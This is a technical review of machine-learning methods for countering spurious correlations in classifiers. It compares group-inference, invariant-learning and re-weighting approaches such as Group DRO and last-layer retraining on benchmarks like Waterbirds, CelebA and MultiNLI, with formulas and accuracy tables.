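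After the examples of a class are split by their nearest centre, the equally weighted average of the two parts' means gives the centre that the class would have without the dependence. The method then rescales each feature to move examples towards this corrected centre, which shrinks the cluster features and leaves the core features unchanged. It then refits the classifier on equal samples from the two parts. Worst-group accuracy rose from 72.6% to 91.1% on Waterbirds, from 47.2% to 84.3% on CelebA, and from 31.2% to 70.2% on CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays.

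*ProME* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar distance but makes a cruder split. It scores each training example by the similarity of its features to the centre of its own class minus their similarity to the centre of the other class. The lower-scoring half of the training set becomes one environment and the rest becomes the other, and further training penalizes differences in loss between them. Only 5% of the Waterbirds training images have a background that conflicts with their label, so even with a perfect ordering, only 10% of the lower half would be conflicting images. *ProME* reports 68%, but this figure appears to come from test images, half of which conflict.

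### Which scores are comparable

Every method in the table below works without group labels on the training images, but some use them on the validation images. The ERM column gives the baseline that each paper reports for Waterbirds.

| Method | Use of validation data | ERM, Waterbirds | Method, Waterbirds | Method, CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEORGE | No group labels | 63.3% | 76.2% | 53.7% |
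| GRASP | No group labels | 60.8% | 68.5% | – |
| Neural classification trees | No group labels | 63.3% | 88.0% | 86.1% |
| SAGE | None; generates its own images | 73.2% | 89.5% | 85.7% |
| Let Samples Speak | No group labels, but learns the rescaling on these images | 72.6% | 91.1% | 84.3% |
| JTT | Group labels, to choose settings | – | 86.7% | 81.1% |
| ProME | Group labels, to choose settings and fit the last layer | 74.9% | 93.1% | 89.3% |

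Having group labels on a few hundred validation images can matter more than the choice of method for inferring groups. Luo and colleagues report that JTT's worst-group accuracy on CelebA is 81.1% when engineers use group labels to choose its settings, but 40.6%, below ERM, when they don't. *Let Samples Speak* lists the 81.1% as a result obtained without validation labels, but the papers on SAGE, ProME and neural classification trees all contradict that listing.

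ProME's lead also comes mostly from the labelled validation images. Wang and colleagues compared four variants of its first stage on Waterbirds. Worst-group accuracy ranged from 69% to 81% before they refitted the last layer on images with known groups, and was between 90% and 92% afterwards. Refitting the last layer of an ordinary ERM network in the same way gives 92.9%, so the inferred environments can account for little of the 93.1%.

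Even unlabelled validation data can help if they are balanced, as they are in Waterbirds. Sohoni and colleagues weighted the Waterbirds validation images to match the training proportions, which is closer to what an engineer would have. GEORGE scores 76.2% with this weighting and 83.3% without it. *Let Samples Speak* learns its rescaling from the same balanced images, so its Waterbirds score is probably inflated. Its CelebA score doesn't have this advantage, because the validation set there has nearly the same proportions as the training set.

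### How mixed clusters dilute a small group

The purity of a cluster is the share of its examples that have the cluster's most common attribute. If 80 of 100 images in a cluster show water, its purity is 80%. The purity of a clustering is the average purity of its clusters, weighted by their size.

Suppose there are 1,000 waterbirds, 950 on water and 50 on land, and a clustering method puts 90% of each group in the right cluster. The land cluster then contains 45 birds on land and 95 on water, so only 32% of its birds are on land. If a classifier gets 40% of the birds on land and 1% of those on water wrong, its error in this cluster is 13.5%, well below its 40% error on birds on land.

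Overall purity is 95%, but a single cluster with all 1,000 birds would also have a purity of 95%. In this example, purity doesn't improve until the method sorts more than 95% of the birds correctly.

The table shows the effect of re-weighting the examples so that both clusters count equally, with the same pattern among landbirds. The last column uses the earlier model with two normally distributed features, μ = σ = 1 and clearly visible clusters. It assumes that birds in the wrong cluster are typical of their group.

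| Birds in the right cluster | Land birds' share of the land cluster | Overall purity | Total weight of conflicting examples | Error on conflicting examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No clustering | – | 95% | 5% | 68% |
| 90% | 32% | 95% | 16% | 43% |
| 98% | 72% | 98% | 36% | 24% |
| 99% | 84% | 99% | 42% | 20% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 50% | 16% |

Sorting 90% of the birds into the correct group removes about half of the avoidable error. Removing most of the rest requires near-perfect sorting, because the aligned group is 19 times as large as the conflicting one, and even a small share of misplaced aligned birds can outnumber the conflicting birds.

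### How pure the clusters need to be

Luo and colleagues measured the purity of SAGE's clusters on the combined training and validation images. The third column below gives the purity when each label is treated as a single cluster, calculated from their group counts. MetaShift consists of photographs of cats and dogs with different objects in the background.

| Data set | Number of clusters | Purity with one cluster per label | Purity of SAGE's clusters | Worst-group accuracy, ERM | Worst-group accuracy, SAGE |
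|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 180 | 86.0% | 93.7% | 73.2% | 89.5% |
| CelebA | 1,089 | 58.0% | 98.2% | 44.6% | 85.7% |
| MetaShift | 113 | 63.2% | 72.5% | 64.2% | 79.1% |

Compared with using one cluster per label, SAGE's clusters remove about 96% of the mixing on CelebA, 55% on Waterbirds and 25% on MetaShift. Part of this reduction comes from having more clusters, because purity tends to rise as clusters get smaller and reaches 100% when each contains a single image.

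Luo and colleagues conclude that adding images from rare clusters can help even when the clusters match the backgrounds poorly. Their 15-point gain on MetaShift doesn't measure how much cluster purity matters, though, because the training set has no conflicting examples for any clustering to find. Every training cat is on a bed or a sofa, and every training dog is with a bench or a bike. All the test images show a shelf, which never occurs in training. The gain must therefore come from something other than recovering conflicting examples, such as more varied images or the refitted last layer.

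GEORGE's results on CelebA are better evidence, because Sohoni and colleagues changed only the features they clustered. With features from the ERM network, blond men made up as little as 14% of the cluster that matched them best, compared with 6% of all blond people, and worst-group accuracy was 53.7%. With features from BiT, a network pretrained on a large general collection of images, blond men made up at least 93% of their best-matching cluster, and worst-group accuracy rose to 87.3%, two points below the result with true groups. The BiT cluster could miss nearly a third of the blond men, while the ERM cluster missed at most 12%, so keeping other examples out of a small group's cluster apparently matters more than including all its members.

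Other results don't fit a simple threshold. If the hard landbird branch of the neural classification tree received all the landbirds on land that the easy branch did not, the training counts imply that only about 36% of the birds in it had conflicting backgrounds. The tree still reached 88.0% on Waterbirds. The aligned birds in that branch are there because the network misclassified them, so the background may not have helped much with them either. If so, giving them more weight would do less damage than the calculation above suggests.

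### Where group inference goes wrong

Clusters can reflect an attribute unrelated to the shortcut. Most of these methods cluster within each label, because clustering all images together would often recover the labels. Even within a label, cat photographs may differ most in breed or pose. GEORGE often split the 7s in U-MNIST into two handwriting styles, and Luo and colleagues warn that some of SAGE's rare clusters may reflect pose or lighting. Extra weight on such a cluster is often harmless, but it leaves less weight for the conflicting group.

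Poor clusters can also reduce worst-group accuracy. When Zeng and colleagues applied DBSCAN to the features of Waterbirds images instead of the gradients, the adjusted Rand index was 0.04, and worst-group accuracy fell to 14.2%, far below that of ERM. Clustering also doesn't identify which attribute's relation to the label will change in new data, a problem discussed in the next section.

In other cases, the features no longer separate the cluster. On CelebA, for example, the ERM features mixed blond men with blond women, although the network treated the two groups very differently. If the features had lost the cluster completely, a last layer fitted to them could not use it, so the cluster would not harm that classifier. The danger arises when an engineer infers groups from one network's features and then trains another network on the images, where the cluster is still visible. Better general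 features don't always solve this. On the other three data sets, GEORGE did better with the ERM network's own features than with BiT's, so an engineer has to choose between them without group labels to check the choice. A later section covers another option, features learned on a related task.

Several shortcuts at once are harder still. Suppose the background matches the label in 95% of images, a watermark independently matches it in 90%, and the network follows the background. Among 1,000 images with one label, it gets about 50 wrong. If an engineer gives these 50 as much total weight as the other 950, the background stops predicting the label. But only about 5 of the 100 images that conflict with the watermark are among the mistakes, so the watermark still matches the label in 90% of both groups, and the retrained network can switch to it.

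Gradients have the same limitation. They shrink towards zero for all correctly classified examples, which Zeng and colleagues acknowledge hides any subgroups among them. Garg and colleagues found a milder form of the problem in a Colored MNIST with five classes and five colours. The hard branch of each class collected 84% of the digits with the wrong colour, but it mixed the four wrong colours about equally. Clustering the features could in principle separate every combination of attributes, but each additional two-valued attribute doubles the number of groups. Eight such attributes would give 256 combinations for each label, while the Waterbirds training set has only 240 conflicting images in total.

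## Whether data alone can show which cluster is spurious

*ZIN* (Lin et al., 2022) proves that labelled examples alone cannot show which feature is spurious. A clustering method may separate waterbirds on land from waterbirds on water, but someone still has to decide whether the classifier should ignore the background or the bird.

### Two processes behind one data set

Suppose the training data come from several environments, such as hospitals or years, and nobody recorded which example came from which. The argument has three premises:

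- A method that receives only examples and labels can learn, at best, their joint distribution p(x,y). More data make the estimate more precise but add nothing else.
- Whether a feature is core depends on the process that generates the data. Lin and colleagues count the direct causes of the label as core, because the label's probability given its causes stays the same when other parts of the process change.
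- For every process with core and spurious features, a second process produces the same p(x,y) but has the spurious features as core and a core feature as spurious.

The method returns the same classifier for both processes, so it must be wrong about at least one of them.

The third premise follows from the rules of probability. With one core feature v and one spurious feature s,

p(v,s,y) = p(v)·p(y|v)·p(s|y,v) = p(s)·p(y|s)·p(v|y,s).

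The first product describes a process that draws v, then the label, then s. The second describes a process that draws s, then the label, then v, and it gives the same distribution of data.

Lin and colleagues illustrate this with a label and two features that each take the value 0 or 1. The features can stand for shape and colour in Colored MNIST. Each process has two environments of equal size:

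| Process | Environment | Shape matches the label | Colour matches the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (shape is core) | 1 | 75% | 80% |
| A (shape is core) | 2 | 75% | 90% |
| B (colour is core) | 1 | 80% | 85% |
| B (colour is core) | 2 | 70% | 85% |

After pooling, shape matches the label in 75% of examples and colour in 85% under either process. Both match in 63.75% of examples, only colour in 21.25%, only shape in 11.25% and neither in 3.75%. The two processes therefore cannot be distinguished from the pooled data, although they could be from the separate environments.

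Suppose the spurious feature matches the label in only 10% of new examples. A classifier that follows shape is then right 75% of the time under process A and 10% under process B, while one that follows colour is right 10% of the time under A and 85% under B. A rule that hedges between the two, even by answering partly at random, cannot exceed 55% accuracy under both processes.

### The experiment

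Lin and colleagues turned both processes into images. Process A is the usual Colored MNIST. For process B they built MCOLOR, in which colour determines the label apart from random flips and the digit's shape is spurious. They compared ERM with three other methods:

- Invariant risk minimization (IRM) looks for features on which a single classifier is optimal in every recorded environment.
- Environment inference for invariant learning (EIIL) guesses the environments from an ERM classifier's outputs, then applies a method such as IRM.
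- Learning from failures (LfF) trains one network to pick up easy patterns and a second one with more weight on the examples that the first gets wrong.

| Method | Uses recorded environments | Test accuracy, shape is core | Test accuracy, colour is core |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| LfF | No | 21.2% | 74.2% |
| EIIL | No | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| IRM | Yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |
| ERM given only the core feature | No | 72.1% | 85.0% |

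Only IRM did well on both data sets. EIIL beat ERM by 53 points on the usual benchmark but scored 62 points below it on the other. ERM's training accuracy was nearly the same on the two data sets, 86.4% and 86.3%, so it could not be used to tell which case applied.

### Recorded environments

IRM splits a classifier into a part that computes a score Φ(x) and a multiplier w, fixed at 1. As Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2020) write it in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, the practical version minimizes

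Σ_e [ R_e(Φ) + λ·‖∇_w R_e(w·Φ)‖ ],

where R_e is the average loss in environment e. The second term is positive if making all scores larger or smaller would reduce the loss in that environment. Under process A, the best score from colour alone has size log 4 = 1.39 in the first environment and log 9 = 2.20 in the second. No single value suits both, so using colour incurs a penalty. The best score from shape is log 3 = 1.10 in both environments.

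Data can show which cluster is spurious only if every spurious feature changes its relation to the label between at least two recorded environments, while the core features keep theirs. Chen, Bian and colleagues (2023) call this condition variation sufficiency in *Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?* For example, grass counts as invariant if cows stand on it in every environment. If hospitals diagnose pneumonia by different standards, invariant risk minimization (IRM) may reject lung features because their relation to the label varies between hospitals. *Bayesian Environment Invariant Regression* (2026) also requires, for its own model, that spurious features not exactly compensate for an omitted core feature.

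Good environments do not guarantee success either. Creager and colleagues note that IRM's guarantee assumes a linear process and many environments, and that neither IRM nor similar methods consistently beat ERM in a careful comparison on image tasks.

### Auxiliary variables

Often nobody has defined environments, but each example has a date or a location. ZIN, the method that Lin and colleagues propose, learns to sort examples into environments using only such an auxiliary variable Z. It searches for the split that makes the classifier look least invariant, while the classifier learns to look invariant under that split. They prove that ZIN finds the core features under two main conditions, where H is the uncertainty about the label that remains once the listed variables are known:

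- H(y|v, ρ(Z)) = H(y|v) for every split ρ(Z). Once the core features are known, the environment says nothing more about the label.
- For every spurious feature s, some split makes H(y|s, ρ(Z)) smaller than H(y|s) by at least a fixed amount.

If Z is a date that separates the two environments of process A, knowing Z reduces the uncertainty about the label given colour from 0.610 to 0.595 bits but doesn't change the uncertainty given shape. This drop is clear with unlimited data but small enough to miss in a small sample.

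The first condition excludes causes and effects of the label, as well as splits based on the label itself. If one environment contains all the waterbirds and the other all the landbirds, the environment determines the label, and even the bird's body looks like an unstable predictor. Lin and colleagues show that assigning each training example freely to an environment, as EIIL does, violates the condition for this reason.

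A test of ZIN on CelebA used smiling as the label and gender as the spurious attribute. Worst-case test accuracy was 47.6% for ERM, 47.6% for ZIN with one other facial attribute as Z, and 67.3% for ZIN with seven. IRM, which received the gender labels, reached 75.0%. One of the seven attributes is high cheekbones, which a smile may make more prominent, so the first condition is doubtful here. An engineer cannot check that condition without knowing the core features.

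### The belief that the shortcut is easier to learn

EIIL replaces outside information with a belief about ERM. It has three steps:

1. Train a reference classifier with ERM.
2. Keep it fixed and assign the training examples to two environments so that the IRM penalty is as large as possible.
3. Train a new classifier on these environments with IRM or Group DRO.

If the reference model uses only the spurious feature, the most damaging split puts the examples where that feature agrees with the label in one environment and the rest in the other. On Waterbirds, EIIL raised worst-group accuracy from 60.3% to 78.7%, while Group DRO with the true groups reached 84.6%. EIIL worked better on this dataset when the reference model was not fully trained, probably because ERM learns to use the background early in training.

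Creager and colleagues also show that EIIL fails when its reference model relies on the core feature instead of the spurious one. They varied the share of flipped labels in Colored MNIST. With more than 20% flipped, ERM relies on colour, and EIIL matches or beats IRM trained with the original environments. With fewer than 10% flipped, shape predicts the label better than colour, so the reference model relies on shape. EIIL then treats shape as the spurious feature and fails, although plain ERM would have done well. When they programmed the reference model to use colour, EIIL worked at every noise level. EIIL also fails on MCOLOR, where colour is the core feature and ERM relies on it.

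Nishikawa-Toomey and colleagues explicitly make a similar assumption, that spurious features are simpler to learn. They say that inputs alone are not enough to distinguish spurious features from invariant ones.

Chen, Bian and colleagues instead restrict how strongly the features predict the label. In their example, the core feature matches the label 80% of the time in both environments, while the spurious feature matches it 90% of the time in one and 70% in the other. When the environments are pooled, both features match 80% of the time, and exchanging them leaves the data unchanged. Their "variation consistency" assumption requires the same feature, core or spurious, to be the stronger predictor in every environment. They say this resolves the counterexample in *ZIN*. But colour is stronger than shape in all four environments in the table above, so both processes satisfy the assumption.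 Choosing between them also requires knowing whether the stronger feature is the spurious one, or having a helper model known to follow the spurious feature.

### A validation set with group labels

The methods in *Just Train Twice* (2021) and *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting* (2023) both need a validation set with group labels for the best results.

The attribute people choose to annotate determines which cluster is treated as spurious. For example, one classifier for the pooled digits might follow shape and another colour. If annotators record colour, the groups are combinations of label and colour. The shape classifier is then 75% accurate in every group, while the colour classifier's worst-group accuracy is zero, so an engineer picks the shape classifier. If annotators record shape instead, the colour classifier is 85% accurate in every group and the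 shape classifier's worst-group accuracy is zero. A few hundred annotations can be enough to choose between the classifiers, but only because someone has already decided which attribute should not matter.

Unlabelled examples from the target are another source of information, which a later section covers.

### What inferred groups have to achieve

Even a correct belief about the shortcut doesn't guarantee useful groups. *When Does Group Invariant Learning Survive Spurious Correlations?* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2022) gives two necessary criteria for methods that infer groups and then look for features whose relation to the label is the same in every group. The paper assumes that core and spurious features are independent within each label.

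The falsity exposure criterion requires that any function of the spurious features that predicts the label must predict it better in some groups than in others. If a function predicts the label equally well in every group, the classifier can use it without penalty. The previous section's example, in which the background matches the label in 95% of images and the watermark in 90%, fails this criterion when the images are split by whether the background matches the label. The watermark then predicts the label equally well in both groups, so it looks invariant.

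Their label balance criterion requires the labels to have the same proportions in every group. Suppose a given body is three times as common among waterbirds as among landbirds. In a group with equal numbers of both labels, a bird with that body has a 75% probability of being a waterbird. In a group where waterbirds outnumber landbirds by 4 to 1, the probability is 92%. Because this probability differs between the groups, a classifier that uses only the body fails the invariance requirement.

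Chen, Xiong and colleagues designed SCILL to meet both criteria. It divides the examples by the output of a reference classifier until that output no longer predicts the label within a group. It then re-weights the examples so that every group has the same label proportions. With the background and watermark, an ideal reference classifier would produce four groups, one for each combination of the two features. Neither feature varies within a group, so neither can predict the label there. However, the weights can be extreme. With 1,000 images of each label, the group where both features indicate "waterbird" contains 855 waterbirds and 5 landbirds, so each landbird must count 171 times as much as a waterbird.

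One test used digits with two shortcuts, colour and a patch, where the best possible classifier without shortcuts reaches about 75% accuracy. Using IRM and choosing settings by the inferred groups, EIIL reached 51.0% and SCILL 67.5%. IRM reached only 50.7% when given the exact groups that EIIL tries to find, so poor sorting does not explain EIIL's low score. SCILL reached 70.9% with strata built from the true shortcuts, but deliberately wrong label weights reduced this to 56.2%.

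These criteria are still subject to the impossibility result. SCILL's guarantee requires a reference classifier that uses only spurious features. For a language task, the researchers trained the reference classifier on hand-crafted features of sentence structure, so they had already decided what the final classifier should ignore.

### How much the environments must differ

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, ask how different recorded environments must be to reveal the core features. For a candidate set V of feature directions, they define the invariance gap as

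I(V) = max over e ≠ e′ of E[ KL( p_e(y|x_V) ‖ p_e′(y|x_V) ) ],

where x_V is the part of the input along V. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far two distributions differ and is zero only if they are the same. The core directions have a gap of zero. The criterion identifies them if no other set with the same number of directions has a gap of zero.

Zhou and colleagues analyse a linear model with normally distributed features. There are d directions in total, k of them core. In environment e the spurious features equal μ_e·y plus noise, where μ_e lists how strongly each follows the label. The differences between environments form the matrix

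F = Σ_(e<e′) (μ_e − μ_e′)(μ_e − μ_e′)ᵀ.

If F has rank d − k, its largest possible value, the environments expose every spurious direction, and the criterion identifies the core directions except in rare cases where effects cancel exactly. If μ_e is the same in every environment, no amount of data is enough to identify the core directions.

Even data from many environments may not show which features are spurious. Suppose two spurious features follow the label with strengths (1, 2), (2, 3) and (3, 4) in three hospitals. Each feature's strength changes, but the second feature minus the first equals the label plus noise with the same distribution in every hospital. A classifier can use this difference, and comparing the hospitals will not reveal that it is spurious. The differences between the hospitals' strength pairs all point along (1, 1), so they have rank 1 instead of 2. Changing the third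 pair to (3, 3) raises the rank to 2.

Full rank requires at least d − k + 1 environments. A network with 2,048 features and ten core directions would need 2,039. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, however, and fewer environments can work when the spurious variation has a simpler structure. When the differences cover all directions well, the number of examples needed per environment is proportional to

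k(d − k) / (|E|·γ²),

where |E| is the number of environments and γ measures how far they differ. Halving the differences quadruples the data needed.

Zhou and colleagues report that IRM's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 74% with "low diversity" to 86% with "high diversity". This is weak evidence for the theory, because they created the high-diversity setting by removing the shared association. ERM, which ignores environments, improved even more, from 68% to 84%.

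### Identifiable but hard to find

Even when the data determine the core features, there may be no fast algorithm for finding them. *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* (Gu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) proves that it is NP-hard to decide whether some set of features has the same nonzero best linear predictor in two environments. This holds even when the covariances in both environments are known exactly and the core features are identifiable. Unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no algorithm solves every case in time that grows only as a power of the number of features. With 30 features, an exhaustive search would have to check about a billion subsets.

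Zhou and colleagues prove that, on some problems with sampled data, fast algorithms need more examples than exhaustive search, provided that a hardness assumption holds. These problems have a single core direction and as few as two environments, and exhaustive search succeeds on them with a moderate number of examples. Any fast algorithm that succeeded with as many examples could also recover a hidden sparse pattern, which they assume is computationally hard. They don't claim that this assumption follows from established ones, and the result concerns the worst case. In simulations, the best fast method needed up to 27 times as many examples as exhaustive search.

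Real problems may be easier. Zhou and colleagues list several kinds of structure that let fast methods work, such as spurious features whose correlation with the label visibly changes between environments. They place Colored MNIST, CelebA and Waterbirds roughly in that category.

### Why methods without group labels succeed on benchmarks

Several papers report good results without group labels, which seems to contradict the theorem. *Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation* (2024) claims that group labels are unnecessary even for validation. Its method refits the last layer on equal numbers of examples with high and low ERM loss, and uses inferred environments to choose settings. *Just Mix Once* (2022) reports preliminary results on bird images, where a method without group labels scores only about five points below Just Train Twice tuned with group labels.

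The theorem allows such successes if the benchmark satisfies the method's assumption. Refitting on high-loss examples helps if those examples conflict with the shortcut, and researchers choose benchmarks on which ERM follows the shortcut. The balanced validation set of Waterbirds also helps, because even average accuracy on it favours models that use the bird rather than the background. On CelebA, whose validation set is not balanced in this way, *Unsupervised Concept Discovery Mitigates Spurious Correlations* (2024) finds that many group-inference methods do worse than ERM without group-labelled validation data, although its own method still does well.

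The Waterbirds training set can also arise from a task in which these methods fail. Suppose an agency wants to classify scenes as wetland or dry land. A clerk mislabels 15% of the water scenes and 1.6% of the land scenes, and an editor then pastes a bird onto each picture to match the clerk's label. The data have the same proportions as Waterbirds, but the background is now the core feature and the bird is the spurious one. In later pictures, either kind of bird may appear on either background.

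The neural classification tree from the previous section classified at least 88% of the images in every Waterbirds group by the bird, so it would get at most 12% of the scenes right on the agency's conflicting pictures. The 2019 ERM network would get 40% right in the group where it did worst on Waterbirds. An engineer would need to know that the label means "wetland" to reject the tree, because the images and the 0s and 1s are the same in both tasks. *Group Robust Classification Without Any Group Information* (2023), which also trains and validates without group labels, acknowledges that existing benchmarks differ from real situations in which the biased combinations of attributes are unknown.

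## Re-weighting examples to break the dependence

If a bird classifier should ignore the background, the simplest remedy is to change how much each training example counts, while keeping the same model and images. Most versions require each example's group, which an engineer either has on record or infers with the methods described earlier.

### Importance weights

ERM minimizes the average loss on the source distribution, but the engineer cares about the average loss on the target. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, start from a standard identity that turns one average into the other:

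E_target[loss] = E_source[w · loss], where w = p_target(x,y,c) / p_source(x,y,c).

Each of the two distributions is a product p(x|y,c)·p(y,c). For a spurious dependence as defined earlier, p(x|y,c) is the same in source and target, so it cancels and leaves

w(y,c) = p_target(y,c) / p_source(y,c).

The importance weight therefore depends only on the group, so computing it doesn't require a model of the images. The formula fails if the target contains a group that the source lacks. In the harder version of Waterbirds, for example, no weight can compensate for the empty groups.

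Take two balanced labels and two balanced clusters with a ρ of 0.9, and a target in which they are independent. Aligned examples get a weight of 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 and conflicting ones a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5. The weighted average is noisier than an ordinary one because it depends heavily on a few examples. A common measure of this is the effective sample size,

n_eff = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²,

the number of equally weighted examples that would give about the same precision if the loss varied equally in every group. It comes to n / (0.9 × 0.56² + 0.1 × 5²), or 36% of n. For a balanced target the general formula is 4ρ(1 − ρ), which gives 19% at a ρ of 0.95 and 4% at 0.99. These figures are direct calculations, as are the other weights and sample sizes below that have no named source.

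The engineer also has to know p_target(y,c), and the next section discusses how to estimate it. Most of the methods below don't need this estimate because they have a built-in target.

### Balancing the groups

The usual choice is to weight each example by the inverse of its group's share of the training data, which assumes a target distribution where all groups are equally common. In Waterbirds, each waterbird on land then counts 62 times as much as each landbird on land, and the effective sample size drops from 4,795 images to about 650.

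This choice also makes the two labels equally common, which the engineer may not want. The weight p(y)·p(c)/p(y,c) breaks the dependence but keeps the overall proportions of birds and backgrounds. This weight is 14.7 for waterbirds on land and 0.27 for waterbirds on water. The effective sample size rises to about 1,200.

Subsampling has the same target as equal group weights, but it randomly discards examples until every group is the size of the smallest. In Waterbirds this leaves 224 images, about a third of the effective sample size under weighting. For large networks, subsampling often does no worse than weighting despite this loss of data.

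### Group DRO

Group distributionally robust optimization (Group DRO) doesn't fix the weights in advance. It looks for the parameters θ that minimize the highest average loss in any group:

min_θ max_g L_g(θ) = min_θ max_q Σ_g q_g·L_g(θ),

where L_g is the average loss in group g and the q_g are non-negative and sum to 1. The two forms are equal because the worst mixture of groups always consists of the worst group alone. The implicit target is therefore whichever mixture of the groups is hardest for the current classifier.

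Sagawa and colleagues proposed an algorithm in 2019 that updates q and θ in turn:

1. Draw a group g and an example from it, and compute the loss.
2. Multiply q_g by exp(η·loss), where η is a step size, and rescale all the q's so that they sum to 1.
3. Take a gradient step on θ for that example, scaled by q_g.

Suppose four groups each start with 25% of the weight and have losses of 2, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. After one update for each group with η = 0.1, the first group has 29%. A group keeps gaining weight while it stays difficult and loses weight once the classifier has learned it. The re-weighting adds less than 5% to the training time.

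Sagawa and colleagues also show that if the loss is a convex function of the parameters, the Group DRO solution is a minimizer of the weighted loss for some set of fixed weights, though finding those weights is as hard as solving the original problem. For non-convex losses, such as those of neural networks, there may be no such weights.

Accuracy also tends to drop more from training to test in small groups than in large ones. In one Waterbirds model, it fell by 15.4 percentage points in the smallest group and 1.0 in the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the group's size and C is a constant to tune. With C = 2, this adds 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the 3,498 landbirds on land. Worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%.

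### Retraining only the last layer

All these methods train the whole network on re-weighted data. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) argue in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* that this is often unnecessary, because an ordinary network already computes good core features but gives them too little weight in its last layer.

Replacing the backgrounds of Waterbirds test images with plain grey raised the worst-group accuracy of an ERM network trained on the usual data from 73.8% to 93.7%. The accuracy of a network trained without any conflicting examples rose from 38.4% to 94%. Both had learned to recognize the birds almost as well as a network trained on balanced data, which reached 94.7%.

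Their method, deep feature reweighting (DFR), has three steps:

1. Train a network with ERM on all the training data, without group labels.
2. Take held-out images with known groups and subsample them until the groups are equally large.
3. Discard the last layer and fit a new one to these images by logistic regression, with a penalty on the absolute size of the weights that sets many of them to zero.

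Kirichenko and colleagues repeat the last step on ten random balanced subsets, each with 532 images for Waterbirds or 728 for CelebA, and average the results. The data have to be held out, because they found that reusing training images worked considerably less well. The implicit target is again a distribution in which all groups are equally common.

The table gives worst-group accuracy, followed by average accuracy with groups weighted by their training proportions. The row for equal group weights comes from the 2019 study, whose own ERM baseline on Waterbirds was lower, at 63.7%. The other rows come from Kirichenko and colleagues, who took some of them from earlier papers. The MultiNLI task is to classify whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The shortcut is negation words, which are more common in contradictions.

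| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 74.9% / 98.1% | 46.9% / 95.3% | 65.9% / 82.8% |
| Equal group weights | 88.0% / 95.1% | 83.3% / 92.9% | 64.8% / 81.2% |
| Subsampling | 89.1% / – | 85.6% / – | 68.9% / – |
| Group DRO | 91.4% / 93.5% | 88.9% / 92.9% | 77.7% / 81.4% |
| DFR | 92.9% / 94.2% | 88.3% / 91.3% | 74.7% / 82.1% |

Giving every group equal weight failed on MultiNLI, where it seemed to favour the rarest group at the expense of the others. Group DRO avoids this by lowering a group's weight once its loss is low. DFR does about as well as Group DRO with far fewer group labels, but it uses them to fit the model as well as to choose settings.

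DFR works only if the ERM network has learned the core features. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this on images where the cluster feature was a simple digit in the top half and the core feature was a harder picture in the bottom half. The network still learned the core feature unless the digit matched the label in every training example and the bottom picture was as complex as a photograph of a car or truck. Refitting the last layer also has a limited effect on what a network relies on. On images whose shape and texture conflict, an ImageNet network followed the shape 21% of the time. Refitting its last layer on images with altered textures raised this to 34%, while training a whole network on them gave 81%.

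### Matching the feature distributions of the classes

Zhao, Li and Zhang (2025), in *Class-Conditional Distribution Balancing for Group Robust Classification*, re-weight examples without any group labels. They want the cluster features z to carry as little information about the label y as possible, so they minimize

I(z,y) − H(y).

The mutual information, I(z,y), measures how far the distribution of z within each class differs from its distribution overall. It is zero if waterbirds and landbirds have the same mix of backgrounds. H(y) is the uncertainty about the label, which is highest when all labels are equally common. The method has four steps:

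1. Train a network on a random part of the training set, such as half, with an added penalty that pulls the features of each class together. Zhao and colleagues found that networks trained on less data relied more on the cluster, so the resulting features mostly reflect it.
2. Compute these features for all training examples, and find their overall mean μ̄ and covariance C̄.
3. Give the examples of each class k non-negative weights that sum to 1, chosen to bring the weighted mean μ_k and covariance C_k of the class as close as possible to the overall ones.
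4. Train a new classifier on examples drawn with probabilities proportional to these weights.

The distance in step 3 treats each distribution as a single Gaussian:

‖μ_k − μ̄‖² + trace(C_k + C̄ − 2(C̄^½·C_k·C̄^½)^½).

It is zero only when the means and covariances agree. The weights in each class have the same sum, so the method also balances the labels. Its implicit target is a distribution in which the labels are equally common and each background is as common within each class as in the whole training set. Water makes up 26% of the Waterbirds training backgrounds, so exact matching would put 26% of the total weight of each class on images with water backgrounds. A waterbird on land would then count 54 times as much as one on water. Zhao and colleagues obtained less extreme weights, roughly ten times as large for small groups as for large ones.

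A single Gaussian can miss a strong dependence. Suppose the cluster feature of one class is 0.5 in 80% of examples and −2 in the rest, and the other class has the same values with the signs reversed. Both classes then have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and so does the whole data set. The distance is therefore zero and the method changes nothing, even though the sign of the feature matches the label in 80% of examples.

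### Latent groups instead of one Gaussian

Zhao and Zhang (2026), in *Fine-Grained Class-Conditional Distribution Balancing for Debiased Learning*, replace the Gaussians with counts of latent groups. They first train a network on a random 10% of the data. They then keep the half of each class on which this network is most confident, which should contain few conflicting examples, and train a second network on that half. They usually repeat this selection three times. They use the last network's prediction s as a guess at the cluster, and each combination of s and the true label y forms a latent group.

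Let P(s|y) be the share of class y with prediction s, and q(s) the share of all examples with that prediction. The weight

W(s,y) = q(s) / P(s|y)

gives every class the same mix of predictions, with no optimization needed. Zhao and Zhang then divide W by the number of examples in the group to get the weight of a single example. This second division goes well past matching. With the true Waterbirds groups, it would put 95% of the total weight on conflicting examples, so the weighted data would have a ρ of 0.05. The largest weight would be about 1,200 times the smallest, which fits the ratio of 1,000 that Zhao and Zhang report, compared with 100 for ordinary group balancing. They defend the stronger weights on the grounds that large groups are also more varied, so that equalizing their size is not enough.

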